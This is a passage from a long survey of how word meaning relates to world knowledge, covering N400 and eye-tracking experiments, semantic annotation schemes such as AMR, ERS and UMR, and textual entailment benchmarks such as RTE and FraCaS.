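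The timing depended on the measure. By a standard measure, the N400 began at 322 milliseconds for the journeys and 321 for the ladybirds. Dudschig and colleagues also used the method from the 2004 study, which compares the two recordings in successive short time windows. The recordings began to differ at 270 milliseconds, or 380 after a strict statistical correction, compared with 480 in the Dutch data. In a third analysis, the response to the journeys reached a fixed voltage earlier. But a larger wave usually reaches a given voltage sooner even if both waves start together, so this result may reflect the size of the response rather than its timing. Dudschig and colleagues treated it with caution and called the question "far from settled".

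### A peanut in love

A two-step model also predicts that context can't prevent the first step from going wrong. Nieuwland and Van Berkum tested this in *When Peanuts Fall in Love* (2006), using the difference between living and non-living things, which many linguists regard as a basic part of word meaning. In one of their Dutch stories, a psychotherapist sees a patient with emotional problems, who is a sailor in one version and a yacht in the other. The first mention of the yacht produced a larger N400 than the first mention of the sailor. By the third sentence, in which the therapist consoles the patient, "yacht" no longer produced a larger N400, although the verb before it still caused slight difficulty. By the fifth sentence, that difficulty had also disappeared.

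In their second experiment, the stories conflicted with ordinary facts. Forty-two people listened to stories such as one about a peanut who sings about a girl he has just met, followed by either "The peanut was in love" or "The peanut was salted". "Salted" produced the larger N400, even though real peanuts are often salted and never in love.

The result is hard to reconcile with a model in which readers always look up "peanut", find "not alive" and reject "in love" before they consider the story. A defender of selectional restrictions can still say that the story violates none of them, because "in love" requires something with feelings and this peanut has them. Nearly all the listeners said afterwards that they had imagined the objects as cartoon characters. On this account, the restriction is part of the meaning of "in love", and the story determines what satisfies it. Readers would then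 have to consult the story before applying the restriction.

Context changes readers' expectations less for a real place such as Venice than for a peanut with feelings, because readers already know that Venice has canals but have no prior beliefs about the peanut. Hald, Steenbeek-Planting and Hagoort (2007), in *The interaction of discourse context and world knowledge in online sentence comprehension*, gave sixteen people a short passage about Venice, followed by a sentence about the city's many canals or many roundabouts. One passage described gondolas. The other said that the council had replaced traffic lights with other road layouts because of the growing number of cyclists. Compared with the N400 for canals after the gondola passage, the N400 was 2.9 microvolts larger for roundabouts after the gondola passage, but only 1.25 larger for roundabouts after the cyclist passage. It was also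 0.8 larger for canals after the cyclist passage. All three increases began at about 300 milliseconds. Hald and colleagues concluded that neither the passage nor prior knowledge overrides the other. This fits a one-step model, in which readers weigh the two against each other from the start.

*When elephants fly* reports a brain-imaging study with a similar design. Errors of world knowledge affected the left inferior frontal region after a neutral passage, which is consistent with the scans from the trains experiment.

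### Eggs that eat toast

Other experiments suggest that the difference between living and non-living things does have a special status. Paczynski and Kuperberg (2012) compared two kinds of sentence in which the doer of an action did not fit. When the doer was a person unlikely to perform that action, the N400 was much smaller if the word was related to the rest of the sentence. When the doer was inanimate and the verb required a living one, relatedness did not affect the N400. The sentences with inanimate doers also produced a P600, a positive wave at about 600 milliseconds that typically follows grammatical errors.

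In 2003, Gina Kuperberg and colleagues tested the sentence "For breakfast the eggs would only eat toast and jam." "Eat" produced a P600 but no significant increase in the N400, while the merely bizarre "For breakfast the boys would only bury toast and jam" increased the N400 as expected. The researchers suggested that readers briefly try to repair the first sentence by changing its grammar so that the eggs are what somebody eats.

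Readers can treat a mismatch in animacy differently from an unlikely event. But they don't treat all violations of word meaning alike, since a sentence that calls trains "sour" produces a large N400 and one in which eggs eat doesn't. Readers can make sense of the egg sentence by rearranging it, but rearranging the train sentence doesn't help. The response may depend on how a sentence can be repaired as well as on what is wrong with it.

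The order in which brain regions become active may also provide evidence. Pylkkänen (2019), in *The neural basis of combinatory syntax and semantics*, reviewed work on how people combine meanings, much of it on two-word phrases. Activity peaks quickly in the left anterior temporal lobe, and the medial prefrontal cortex becomes active later. Both regions appear to compute meaning rather than grammatical structure, in speaking as well as understanding and in sign language as well as speech. Combining two words thus seems to take more than one stage. This is compatible with a one-step model, which rules out only a separate stage for word meaning before other knowledge is used. The later stage need not be a check against world knowledge, because a reader may need several operations just to put a phrase together.

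### Blackmailing spaghetti

Eye tracking is a more natural measure because people can read at their own speed. In 2007 Tessa Warren and Kerry McConnell compared sentences in which a man used a strainer to drain spaghetti, a blow-dryer to dry it, or a photo to blackmail it. The first event is ordinary, the second is possible but very odd, and the third is impossible and violates a selectional restriction, a limit on what kind of object "blackmail" can take. Readers' first look at "spaghetti" was longer after "blackmail", while the effect of the blow-dryer came somewhat later. Measures based on looking back at earlier words showed similar difficulty with the blow-dryer and blackmail sentences. Warren and McConnell concluded that readers have privileged access to a verb's selectional restrictions.

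Kazunaga Matsuki and colleagues reported in 2011 that world knowledge affects reading immediately. Their readers slowed down as soon as they reached "car" in "Donna used the shampoo to wash her filthy car", compared with the same sentence with "hose" in place of "shampoo". The sentence violates no selectional restriction, and people do sometimes wash cars with shampoo.

Vela-Candelas, Català and Demestre (2022), in *Effects of world knowledge on the prediction of upcoming verbs*, describe both experiments and add one in Spanish. Forty people read that a journalist or a terrorist had interviewed or kidnapped someone called Pedro. Readers spent no longer on the verb in unlikely pairings on their first pass, but they took longer to move beyond it (528 milliseconds against 508) and spent longer on it in total (778 milliseconds against 671). Vela-Candelas and colleagues attribute the delay to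 weak clues, rather than taking it as support for Warren and McConnell. "Pedro" suggests nothing about what happened to him, whereas "shampoo" and "wash" together strongly suggest hair.

This explanation accounts for more of the results than a fixed order does. If readers could use world knowledge only after word meaning, Matsuki's readers should not have reacted so early. The spaghetti result requires only that readers notice some mismatches faster than others. Vela-Candelas and colleagues regard selectional restrictions as coarse generalizations from world knowledge. For example, it is a coarse generalization that only a person can interview someone, and a finer one that journalists usually do the interviewing. A sentence that violates the coarse one is more anomalous, so readers could well notice the mismatch sooner.

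Studies of listeners support the same conclusion. *Prediction in reading*, a 2024 review, describes an experiment by Gerry Altmann and Yuki Kamide in which people looked at a picture of a boy, a cake and some other objects. They looked at the cake sooner when they heard "The boy will eat" than when they heard "The boy will move", and did so before hearing "cake". Warren, Evelyn Milburn and Michael Dickey used the same method in 2016 and found that world knowledge affects such predictions as quickly as selectional restrictions do. The review also cautions that the cake is easy to predict when it is the only edible thing in the picture, so people's looks may not reflect language alone.

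Eye movements and brain responses don't always show the same effects either. *Co‐Registered Eye‐Movements and Brain Potentials Reveal Multiple Effects of Context* (2025) notes that people read predictable words faster, but that evidence is mixed on whether plausible, unexpected words slow them down. For example, readers spent no longer on the surprising word "garden" at the end of "The priest wondered how he could get more people to come to the garden" than in a neutral sentence.

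### Why timing doesn't settle where the line is

Even if readers use word meaning and world knowledge at the same moment, the two could still be different kinds of knowledge. As Martin and colleagues point out, studies suggest that people process a speaker's gestures alongside word meaning in the same period as the N400, and nobody concludes that gestures are part of what words mean. A delay would not prove that there are two kinds either, since a single body of knowledge can contain facts that come to mind quickly and facts that don't.

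Researchers also disagree about what the N400 measures. Lau, Phillips and Poeppel made this point in *A cortical network for semantics*, and Mankowitz (2023), in *Category Mistakes Electrified*, found it still unresolved. Some researchers think the N400 reflects the effort of retrieving a word's meaning from memory, others think it reflects the effort of fitting that meaning into the sentence, and others think it reflects both. Some think it depends on how far readers had already predicted the word, but large replications led by Mante Nieuwland have cast doubt on key evidence that readers routinely predict words.

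If the N400 reflects only retrieval, the Dutch trains experiment doesn't show when readers combine meanings or check facts, because "white" and "sour" may both just be harder to retrieve than "yellow" after "Dutch trains". Likewise, "in love" may just be easier to retrieve after a story full of singing and romance. Dudschig and colleagues propose testing this with "Ladybirds are not stripy", which is true but pairs "ladybirds" with "stripy", as the false "Ladybirds are very stripy" does. The true sentence should produce a smaller N400 than the false one only if the N400 reflects the meaning of the sentence.

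Some philosophers hold that a **category mistake**, such as "The red number is divisible by three," has no truth value. Others hold that it is meaningful but presupposes something false, for example that numbers have colours. Paul Elbourne argued in 2016 that the speed of N400 responses favours the presupposition account. Mankowitz replies that readers need not notice the mistake when the processes behind the N400 take place, so predicting when they notice it does not predict when the N400 begins. To test either theory with N400 timing, its supporters would first have to decide what the N400 reflects and how that process relates to noticing the mistake.

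Another difficulty is that experimenters have to sort their test sentences before they can compare two kinds of mistake, and the sorting already relies on a distinction between word meaning and world knowledge.

| Sentence | Experimenters' classification | What a reader must know to reject it |
|---|---|---|
| Ladybirds are stripy | False | Ladybirds normally have spots |
| Journeys are stripy | Misuse of words | A journey is an event, and events have no surface |
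| The Dutch trains are sour | Misuse of words | Trains aren't food, though one could taste sour to somebody who licked it |
| In a jewellery store one can buy croissants and rings | False | Jewellers don't sell croissants, though bakers do |
| In a jewellery store one can buy brains and rings | Misuse of words | Jewellers don't sell brains, though butchers do |

The sentence about journeys is a convincing example of a word-meaning violation, but the sentence about brains is not. "Buy" accepts "brains" as readily as "croissants", and readers reject both sentences because they know what jewellers sell. If the set contains many sentences like the one about brains, the earlier response that Martin and colleagues found may show that readers notice very strange sentences sooner than mildly strange ones. To test the boundary between word meaning and world knowledge, an experimenter would need pairs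 of sentences that are equally strange and equally unexpected, and that differ only in whether the fault lies in a word's meaning. Katz and Fodor would use their selectional restrictions to choose those pairs. Hobbs treats lexical knowledge as ordinary knowledge about words, so he would not accept that the restrictions identify a separate kind of knowledge.

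## How word senses and sentence structures are annotated

Annotators sort sentences by hand, as experimenters do, but they work on ordinary text and often on thousands of sentences. They attach labels that record part of what each sentence means, and researchers use the labelled text to study language and to train and test programs. Annotators follow written guidelines on what to record, so the people who write the guidelines must decide, at least for practical purposes, how much a reader may add to what the words and grammar supply.

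Readers easily understand "The company fired its accountant last week", but different annotation schemes record quite different things about it. The variant "The accountant was fired last week" leaves out the employer, so it illustrates how schemes treat an unstated participant.

### Choosing a sense for each word

**WordNet**, a lexical database from Princeton University, groups English words into sets of synonyms, each with a short definition. A word has one sense for each set it belongs to, and an annotator picks a sense for every noun, verb, adjective and adverb. "Fired" here belongs with "dismissed" and "sacked", not with the senses for shooting a gun or baking clay. "Company" is a business rather than a unit of soldiers or a troupe of actors. Annotators need some knowledge of the world to choose, since a troupe of actors can also fire its accountant, but they record only the sense they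 chose. The labels don't show who fired whom, so "The accountant fired its company last week" would get the same labels. Annotators also don't label participants that the sentence doesn't mention or link names to Wikipedia.

"Week" is hard to annotate because WordNet has one sense for any seven consecutive days and another for a calendar week starting on a Sunday. Two careful annotators could choose different senses here and still agree about when the accountant lost the job.

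Choices like this limit agreement between annotators. Martha Palmer, Hoa Trang Dang and Christiane Fellbaum studied the verbs from Senseval-2, a 2001 contest for programs that choose word senses. Pairs of annotators had picked the same WordNet sense 71% of the time. Agreement rose to 82% when the researchers merged closely related senses into groups. OntoNotes, a large annotated corpus begun in the mid-2000s, made agreement a condition of using a sense. Annotators labelled a sample of 50 sentences for each word, and if they agreed on less than 90% of them, lexicographers revised the list of senses. OntoNotes therefore shows that people can agree on senses that were chosen because annotators agreed on them. Kilgarriff reported 95% replicability in 1999 for finer senses, but that took professional lexicographers and a further round to settle disagreements.

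Katrin Erk, Diana McCarthy and Nicholas Gaylord asked whether a word in context has a single right sense. In *Investigations on Word Senses and Word Usages* (2009), annotators rated how well each WordNet sense of a word fitted a particular use, on a scale from 1 to 5. In a separate task, they rated how similar two uses of a word were, without a list of senses. Annotators often gave ratings in the middle of the scale and often rated several senses of a word as fitting. For "last week", an annotator could give the calendar sense a 5 and the seven-day sense a 4, which seems to describe the case better than forcing a choice and counting different choices as disagreement. The practical drawback is that a set of ratings doesn't point a program to one dictionary entry or translation, as a single sense can.

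### Recording who did what

**PropBank** annotates semantic roles, which WordNet senses lack. Each verb has a small number of coarse senses, called framesets, and each frameset has its own numbered roles. For "fire" in the sense of dismissal, Arg0 is the employer and Arg1 is the person dismissed. In "The company fired its accountant last week", "the company" is Arg0, "its accountant" is Arg1, and "last week" gets a general label for time. In "The accountant was fired last week", "the accountant" is still Arg1, although it is now the subject.

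In *Guidelines for Propbank framers* (Babko-Malaya, 2005), a frameset stands for a set of grammatical patterns, on Levin's assumption that the patterns a verb occurs in reflect its meaning. This applies the thin view of verb meaning and keeps the number of senses low. According to NAACL's *Semantic Role Labeling Tutorial* (2013), PropBank's annotation of *Wall Street Journal* text has about 4,400 framesets for 3,100 verbs, and annotators agreed on 84% of the main role labels. The annotators label stretches of the sentence, so an unmentioned employer gets no label. They also don't record whom "its" refers to.

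**FrameNet**, the database based on Fillmore's frame semantics, starts from situations instead of individual verbs. "Fire", "sack" and "dismiss" evoke one frame, whose core elements include an Employer and an Employee. FrameNet's *Glossary* defines core elements as those essential to the meaning of the frame. "Last week" fills the element Time, which is non-core because events of every kind happen at some time.

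FrameNet annotators also label omissions by type. In "The accountant was fired last week", the Employer can be left out because a passive verb doesn't need an agent. In "Stephanie contributed $20", the recipient can be left out because the speaker and hearer already know which charity she gave to. A third label covers cases where nobody needs to know what is missing, such as the food in "They ate early". None of these labels identifies the particular employer, charity or food.

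World knowledge thus enters FrameNet mostly through the frames. Whoever wrote the frame for dismissal had to know that a dismissal needs an employer, but an annotator only has to check whether the sentence mentions one. Frame writers decide what belongs to a word's meaning once for each frame, so annotators don't have to decide it again for each sentence.

### One graph for the whole sentence

PropBank roles, word senses, names and pronouns have often been separate annotation projects, each with its own data and its own scoring. Banarescu, Bonial and colleagues (2013), in *Abstract Meaning Representation for Sembanking*, called this situation "balkanized". They pointed to the Penn Treebank, a collection of sentences paired with grammatical trees, which had given researchers one whole-sentence task to improve on year after year. Their **Abstract Meaning Representation** (AMR) was meant to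 do the same for meaning. An annotator reads the sentence and writes down one graph. For the example, it would be:

```
(f / fire-dismiss
   :ARG0 (c / company)
   :ARG1 (p / person
            :ARG0-of (h / have-org-role-91
                        :ARG1 c
                        :ARG2 (a / accountant)))
   :time (w / week
            :mod (l / last)))
```

Here "fire-dismiss" stands in for PropBank's numbered sense, and the letters name the things in the sentence. The second "c" shows that "its" refers to the company.

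AMR omits articles, tense and the difference between singular and plural. Without the week, the graph would also fit "Companies fire their accountants" and "the company's firing of its accountant". AMR also does not distinguish real events from imagined ones. In "The boy wants to go", it gives the wanting and the going the same status, although the boy may never go.

The graph also contains information that the grammar doesn't supply. English leaves open how the accountant is related to the company, but annotators use the standard relation for someone with a position in an organisation, given on the *have-org-role* page of the AMR annotation guidance. The node "person" is also a small inference, because an accountant can be a firm, as Arthur Andersen was when Enron dismissed it in 2002.

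Annotators follow a rule called "limited speculation" (Bonn, Flanigan and colleagues, 2023, *Meaning Representations for Natural Languages Tutorial Part 2*). They represent what the sentence directly contains, and add what a reader would infer only where they can do so consistently. In "Edmund Pope tasted freedom today", for instance, they record that the free person is Pope. Whether they add an inference depends on how reliably they agree on it, whatever kind of knowledge it requires.

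Some annotations include information that the sentence itself doesn't express. Banarescu and colleagues give "The boy doesn't think the team will win" and "The boy thinks the team won't win" the same graph, although the first is true and the second false if the boy has never thought about the match. They also treat an "edible sandwich" as one that somebody can eat, but a "taxable fund" as one that somebody does tax. Making this distinction requires knowledge of funds as well as of the suffix "-able".

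Annotators have linked names to Wikipedia pages since AMR's second release, according to the Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes the data. They put a hyphen where a name has no page. "The company" needs no link because it isn't a name. In "Enron fired its accountant", the annotator would link Enron, though you can't tell from the rules of English alone which Enron is meant.

### Filling in the missing employer

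An AMR graph for "The accountant was fired last week" has no employer, but the surrounding text may identify one. *AMR Beyond the Sentence* (O'Gorman, Regan and colleagues, 2018) describes a layer that annotators add to finished sentence graphs. Software uses PropBank to list the roles that each sentence leaves unfilled, and the annotators link a role to something mentioned elsewhere in the document if they think it fits. If the preceding sentence were "Brightwell is closing its London office", they could link the employer role to Brightwell. In the paper's own example, "Bill left for Paris. He arrived at noon", the unstated destination of "arrived" is Paris.

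Agreement on these unstated roles, measured by kappa (which corrects for chance and is 1 when two people agree perfectly), was 0.59 overall but 0.85 for the cases in which both annotators thought there was something to link. So the disagreements were mostly about whether there was a particular missing participant, rather than who it was. A typical dispute was over whether "that's interesting" meant interesting to the speaker or to people in general.

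Annotators also link parts to wholes, but O'Gorman and colleagues told them not to mark links that come only from world knowledge, such as that Damascus is in Syria. This instruction mainly covers pairs of names that already have Wikipedia links. In the tutorial by Bonn and colleagues, John drives his car to the store, buys milk and puts it in the trunk, and the annotation marks the trunk as part of the car. Readers need world knowledge to make either link, but a program can look up where Damascus is, whereas only the story shows that this trunk belongs to this car. This boundary is sensible for building a corpus, but it separates general facts from facts about the story, not word meaning from world knowledge.

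### Annotating only what the grammar determines

Bender, Flickinger and colleagues (2015) argued in *Layers of Interpretation* that annotators should record sentence meaning separately from speaker meaning, in a form that many applications can reuse. A program that helps somebody eventually needs to know what that person meant, but it receives only the sentence.

To mark it off, they used a strict form of compositionality. The meaning of each combination may depend only on its immediate parts and the rule that joined them, and no later step may overwrite it. Bender and colleagues then sorted the usual kinds of annotation by this test:

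- Who did what to whom passes, because words supply the roles and grammar connects them.
- Tense, negation and quantifiers such as "every" pass in part, since grammar restricts their interpretation without always fixing it.
- Finding what a pronoun refers to fails. Grammar rules out some answers, but choosing among the others takes further reasoning.
- Fine word senses fall outside the test, because they concern the single words and not their combination.
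- What speakers are trying to do, such as hedge or claim authority, fails, since it depends on their goals.

**English Resource Semantics** (ERS) is a representation that fits this definition. It comes from the English Resource Grammar, a computer grammar that linguists have been writing since 1993. In simplified notation, it gives the example sentence this meaning:

- fire(e, x, y), with e in the past
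- company(x), with "the"
- accountant(y), and possessive(y, z)
- pronoun(z), for "its"
- last(w), week(w), and an unspecified relation between e and w

The representation does not identify z with x, so "its" could refer to some other organisation. The possessive also leaves open how the accountant is connected to that organisation. The grammar separates word senses only if they differ in grammatical behaviour, so "fire" could mean either dismissing the accountant or launching them from a cannon. ERS keeps the tense and the articles that AMR drops. If the sentence omits a participant that the verb provides for, ERS keeps that participant's slot and puts an empty variable in it. ERS does not link names to Wikipedia.

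Annotators select these representations rather than writing them. The grammar produces all the analyses it allows, and annotators answer a series of yes-or-no questions in software until one analysis is left. They use world knowledge to do this. For example, "last week" might attach to "accountant", as in "its accountant last week was a Mr Hale", and annotators reject this because they know what the writer most likely meant. But they can only choose between analyses that the grammar produces, so their knowledge of companies helps select the recorded analysis without becoming part of it.

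### Consistency, coverage and cost

AMR's guidelines give "No one ate" and "Every person failed to eat" the same graph because they are true in many of the same circumstances. ERS gives them different representations, and "failed" does suggest that somebody expected the people to eat. Bender and colleagues argue that nobody can know in advance which nuance an application will need. They would count only sentences such as "Kim thinks Sandy gave the book to Pat" and "Kim thinks Sandy gave Pat the book" as exact paraphrases.

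They also expected annotators to be more consistent when choosing between analyses than when writing their own. Three of them annotated 150 sentences from *The Little Prince*. On average, two annotators chose exactly the same representation for 70% of sentences. When the representations were compared piece by piece, on items such as "the company is the one that fires", the overlap was 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1. Banarescu and colleagues had reported a comparable piecewise score of 0.71 for two newly trained annotators on web text. Four experts had scored 0.83 on news and 0.79 on web text when compared with a version they later agreed on.

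The gap between 0.94 and 0.71 overstates the advantage, and Bender and colleagues note that the figures are not directly comparable. The ERS annotators had also written the study, the sentences came from a children's story, and the grammar had already fixed most of the analysis in the same way for every annotator. Bender and colleagues recommend using a grammar this way, though, and it saves time. An expert annotated 2,400 sentences with the grammar in 1,400 minutes, about 35 seconds each, whereas a full AMR takes seven to ten minutes a sentence. AMR's guidelines are 57 pages long, while the ERS study used fewer than a thousand words of advice, though it could also rely on the grammar's documentation.

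One drawback is that the grammar does not cover every sentence. Annotators found an acceptable analysis for only 79% to 88% of the same 150 sentences, depending on the annotator. For the rest, they had to join fragments with a rule that leaves the connection vague. Someone also has to write the grammar first, which in this case had taken more than twenty years.

An AMR annotator needs no grammar and can produce a graph for any sentence a person can understand. Banarescu and colleagues say this also helps research, since others are free to try their own ideas about how sentences relate to meanings. Later work has found a weakness in tying roles to individual words, because a construction can add a role that the verb lacks. Claire Bonial and colleagues propose a way to handle such sentences in the proceedings of the *International Workshop on Designing Meaning Representations (2026)*. "They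 laughed the accountant out of the room" would be an example, since "laugh" by itself has no role for a person who ends up somewhere else.

**UCCA** (Universal Conceptual Cognitive Annotation), which Omri Abend and Ari Rappoport introduced in 2013, goes further from grammar than AMR does. Annotators divide a text into scenes, each an action or a state with its participants. The example has a scene of firing, with the company and the accountant as participants and last week as its time. The scheme has few categories and no list of word senses, so people without training in linguistics can learn it and use it in different languages. It is less detailed, though, because its basic layer labels both the company and the accountant as participants without marking which one did the firing. *Refining Implicit Argument Annotation for UCCA* (2020) adds to the scheme by sorting omitted participants into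 types, such as the unmentioned person who is to act in "Just take the money!"

Whether AMR or ERS is better depends on what the annotation is for. AMR's abstraction helps a search engine that should treat "The company fired its accountant" and "the firing of the company's accountant" alike. ERS is more useful for working out what a sentence entails, because a finished AMR graph doesn't show which parts the annotator inferred. The *Abstract meaning representation (amr) 1.0 specification* presents it as an advantage that AMR is "not a disconnected set of annotation layers", but separate layers would keep that information. Bender and colleagues proposed adding layers for word senses, pronouns and presuppositions on top of the one that grammar provides. Users can simplify ERS later, but they can't recover tense from an AMR graph because AMR omits it.

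### Uniform Meaning Representation

AMR's designers warned that it was heavily biased towards English. *Designing a Uniform Meaning Representation for Natural Language Processing*, by Van Gysel, Vigus and colleagues, presents **Uniform Meaning Representation** (UMR), which is derived mainly from AMR and extends it to other languages, especially those with complex word forms and little annotated text. Annotators can use general roles such as "actor" for languages without a PropBank. UMR also restores some of what AMR drops and adds a part that covers the whole document.

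Under the UMR project's *Uniform Meaning Representation (UMR) 0.9 Specification* (2022), the graph for the accountant example would look much like the AMR graph, but would also mark the firing as a completed event, the author as certain that it happened, and the accountant as one person. The document part would record that "last week" depends on the date of writing and that the firing happened within that week.

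The specification's example is a news story about Edmund Pope, an American whom a Russian court convicted of spying. Annotators use a good deal of outside knowledge to annotate it. They record that the arrest came before the conviction, although no sentence states the order. They also link the man to a Wikipedia page that spells his name "Edmond". But they don't connect the "wrongdoing" he denied with the spying, even though most readers would, because the two are not strictly the same event.

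The annotators also treat unstated participants in different ways. Their graphs for "Pope was flown" and "he was arrested" leave out whoever flew or arrested him. But for "spying charges" they add an unnamed accuser, since the annotation has to show who presents the spying as certain.

| Scheme | The missing employer in "The accountant was fired last week" | "Its" in "its accountant" | Names linked to Wikipedia |
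|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet senses | Not recorded | Not recorded | No |
| PropBank | Not recorded | Not resolved | No |
| FrameNet | Marked as missing, not identified | Not resolved | No |
| AMR | Absent from the sentence graph, but a document layer can identify it | The company | Yes, since the second release |
| English Resource Semantics | An empty slot | Left open | No |
| UCCA | Can be marked as implicit | Not resolved | No |
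| UMR | Absent from the graphs of similar sentences | The company | Yes |

High-quality UMR data is still scarce. Bonn, Bonial and colleagues (2025) released data in Arapaho, Chinese, Czech, English, Latin and Navajo in *Uniform Meaning Representation 2.0*, and version 2.1 followed the same year for Czech and Latin only. In early 2026, the organisers of ÚFAL's *UMR Parsing Shared Task* (2026), the first contest for programs that turn text into UMR, divided the training data into "clean" and "dirty". The clean part was very small and included no Latin, while the much larger dirty part was imperfect or incomplete.

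Two systems took part in the contest, which covered seven languages, including Italian, for which there was no training data. The better one scored 19.43% and the other 19.35%. Producing graphs for single English sentences is much easier. *SETUP* (Markle, Gutierrez Bach and Wein, 2026) reports scores of 84 and 91 on two measures of how closely its program's graphs match human ones. These scores can't be compared directly with the contest's, because the contest also required document-level relations and links from each word to its place in the graph, and it measured the result differently.

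The instructions for annotators are also unsettled. At the 2026 workshop, Hana Hledíková and colleagues reported that the UMR guidelines have no workable criteria for deciding when a noun describes an event. They proposed linking the Czech word for "teacher" to the event of teaching, but not the word for "classroom", which has the same root. Annotators face the same problem with "accountant", which they could record as a person who does accounts or just as a person with a job title.

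UMR annotators, like AMR annotators, work without a computational grammar, so the scheme can be used for languages that lack one. But *Bootstrapping UMRs from Universal Dependencies for Scalable Multilingual Annotation* describes the work as labour-intensive and proposes building a first version of each graph from existing grammatical annotation for annotators to correct and complete. At least part of the annotation then starts from grammar, as Bender and colleagues had recommended for English.

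## The dispute over world knowledge in textual inference

In **natural language inference**, annotators read a text, called the **premise**, and a short statement, called the **hypothesis**, and judge whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. They do not need the notation and content rules used to build a meaning graph, but they still have to know how much of their own knowledge they may use. Anyone who reads "Maria managed to park her van outside the bakery" will accept the hypothesis "Maria parked a vehicle". Whether "Maria can drive" follows depends on what counts as following, and researchers in Palo Alto and at nearby Stanford argued over that question in 2005 and 2006.

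### The PASCAL challenge

Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini launched the Recognising Textual Entailment (RTE) challenge in 2004 with the backing of PASCAL, a European research network. Its first workshop met in Southampton in April 2005. The organizers thought that many applications need to recognize when one text implies another. A program that answers "Did John buy a book?" has to recognize that "John bought a novel yesterday" implies that he did, and a program that summarizes several news stories has to recognize when one sentence repeats another.

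Dagan, Glickman and Magnini (2006), in *The PASCAL Recognising Textual Entailment Challenge*, defined entailment informally. A premise entails a hypothesis if a person who reads the premise would typically infer that the hypothesis is most likely true. They assumed that this person understands the language and has common background knowledge. Contestants received 800 test pairs, and the premise entailed the hypothesis in half of them. The premises came mostly from news reports and averaged 25 words, while the hypotheses averaged 11.

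Textual entailment is looser than logical entailment, because it accepts conclusions that are very probable but not certain and lets readers use facts that the text doesn't state. In one example from the first Recognising Textual Entailment challenge, the premise describes Yemen as an Arab, Islamic and independent sovereign state, and the hypothesis is that the national language of Yemen is Arabic. The official answer is "yes". Korman, Mack and colleagues point out in *Defining Textual Entailment* that a sovereign Arab state could have no national language. Readers make the inference because they know that countries usually have one.

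In a 2007 tutorial, Dagan, Dan Roth and Fabio Massimo Zanzotto spelled out a limit on background knowledge. The hypothesis must follow from the premise and the reader's knowledge together, but not from that knowledge alone. "Maria managed to park her van outside the bakery" therefore doesn't entail "Paris is in France", although every reader would agree that it is. Under this rule, a program also can't search the web for the hypothesis and answer "yes" just because it is true. Neither the definition nor the rule specifies which facts count as common knowledge.

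People seemed to manage without such a list, at least in the clearer cases. For the first data set, the organisers' own two judges agreed on only about 80% of the original pairs. The organisers discarded the disputed pairs and others that looked controversial, removing about a third of the total. Outsiders who labelled parts of what remained agreed with the official answers 91% to 96% of the time. This high agreement shows that many inferences are clear to everybody, but it is weak evidence about those near the border.

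Programs did much worse. Entries in the first challenge got between 50% and 59% right, when guessing would get 50%. Johan Bos and Katja Markert translated the pairs into logic and gave a theorem prover some background facts, including geography from the CIA's factbook. It found proofs for fewer than 4% of the pairs, and a quarter of those proofs were wrong. *The Third PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* (Giampiccolo, Magnini and colleagues, 2007) reports that the organisers of the third challenge offered a pool of resources that contestants could share.

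### FraCaS

An earlier test set had tried to leave the world out. The FraCaS consortium, a European project on computational semantics, published 346 inference problems in 1996. Semanticists wrote them, with sections on quantifiers, plurals, pronouns, ellipsis, adjectives, comparatives, time, verbs and attitudes such as belief. Each problem has one or more premises and a question, and most have the answer "yes", "no" or "don't know". Here are four, with the questions turned into statements and the last problem's two premises combined:

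| Premise | Hypothesis | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| At most ten commissioners spend time at home. | At most ten commissioners spend a lot of time at home. | Yes |
| Either Smith, Jones or Anderson signed the contract. | Jones signed the contract. | Don't know |
| Dumbo is a large animal. | Dumbo is a small animal. | No |
| Smith, who began a report at 8 am, wrote it in two hours. | Smith had finished writing the report by 11 am. | Yes |

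The companies in the FraCaS problems are called ITEL and APCOM, so readers have no outside facts about them. A system that fails on the commissioners problem has mishandled "at most", whereas one that fails on the Yemen problem might lack a fact or might have misunderstood the sentence. But FraCaS sentences are short and simple, and hardly resemble sentences in the news.

Even here, a reader needs some outside knowledge. Answering the question about the report requires knowing that two hours after 8 am is 10 am, and that 10 comes before 11. Few people would call that a fact about English words, but a semanticist can hardly test "in two hours" without relying on it.

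### Three kinds of inference, and some world knowledge

Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch (2005), in *Local Textual Inference*, welcomed the PASCAL challenge but thought it needed a clearer boundary between language and world knowledge. They took its purpose to be testing whether systems understand language, separately from what they know about the world, which is stricter than the organisers' own definition. They then asked what belongs to language.

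Zaenen and colleagues began by setting aside whether a text is true, because nothing in the sentence "The earth is flat" shows that its author is lying or misinformed. A reader can only work out what the author is committed to, so the researchers assumed that authors are trustworthy and identified three kinds of commitment that come from the text.

*Entailments* follow from what the author asserts. If Tony Hall arrived in Baghdad on Sunday night, he was in Baghdad on Sunday night. A thesaurus that lists "murder" as a way of killing supplies the step from "Bill murdered John" to "Bill killed John", but negation reverses the direction of the inference. If Bill didn't kill John, he didn't murder him, but he may have killed him without murdering him. "All" also reverses the direction for the noun that follows. If all companies have to file annual reports, then all Fortune 500 companies do, but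 it doesn't follow that all companies have to file them with the SEC. A program that only checks whether the premise contains the words of the hypothesis will get many of these inferences wrong.

*Conventional implicatures* are commitments that the author makes in passing. Zaenen and colleagues count presuppositions among them, while Potts's chart keeps the two separate. A newspaper that mentions "Hanssen, who sold FBI secrets to the Russians" while reporting his possible punishment commits itself to the claim that he sold them. "Kerry didn't realize that Bush was right" commits the author to Bush's being right, and replacing "realize" with "show" removes the commitment. The grammar of the sentence doesn't reveal the difference. "As the press reported, Ames was a successful spy" commits the author to Ames's success, but the commitment disappears if the sentence begins "According to the press"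 instead.

*Conversational implicatures* depend on the assumption that a cooperative author says as much as she knows. If Sue says that she has four children, we conclude that she has no more than four. "I had the time to read your paper" suggests that I read it, though I could go on to say that I played tennis instead. Context can cancel such inferences, but the PASCAL pairs had hardly any context, so Zaenen and colleagues proposed accepting the inferences unless the sentence itself cancels them. They excluded implicatures that depend on a particular situation, such as what a reader concludes from a letter of recommendation that praises only the candidate's handwriting.

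Later guidelines took a similar view of numbers. Korman and colleagues report an example from the 2009 challenge in which "30 people were killed" in a train accident does not entail that 27 people died, presumably because "27 people died" suggests that only 27 did.

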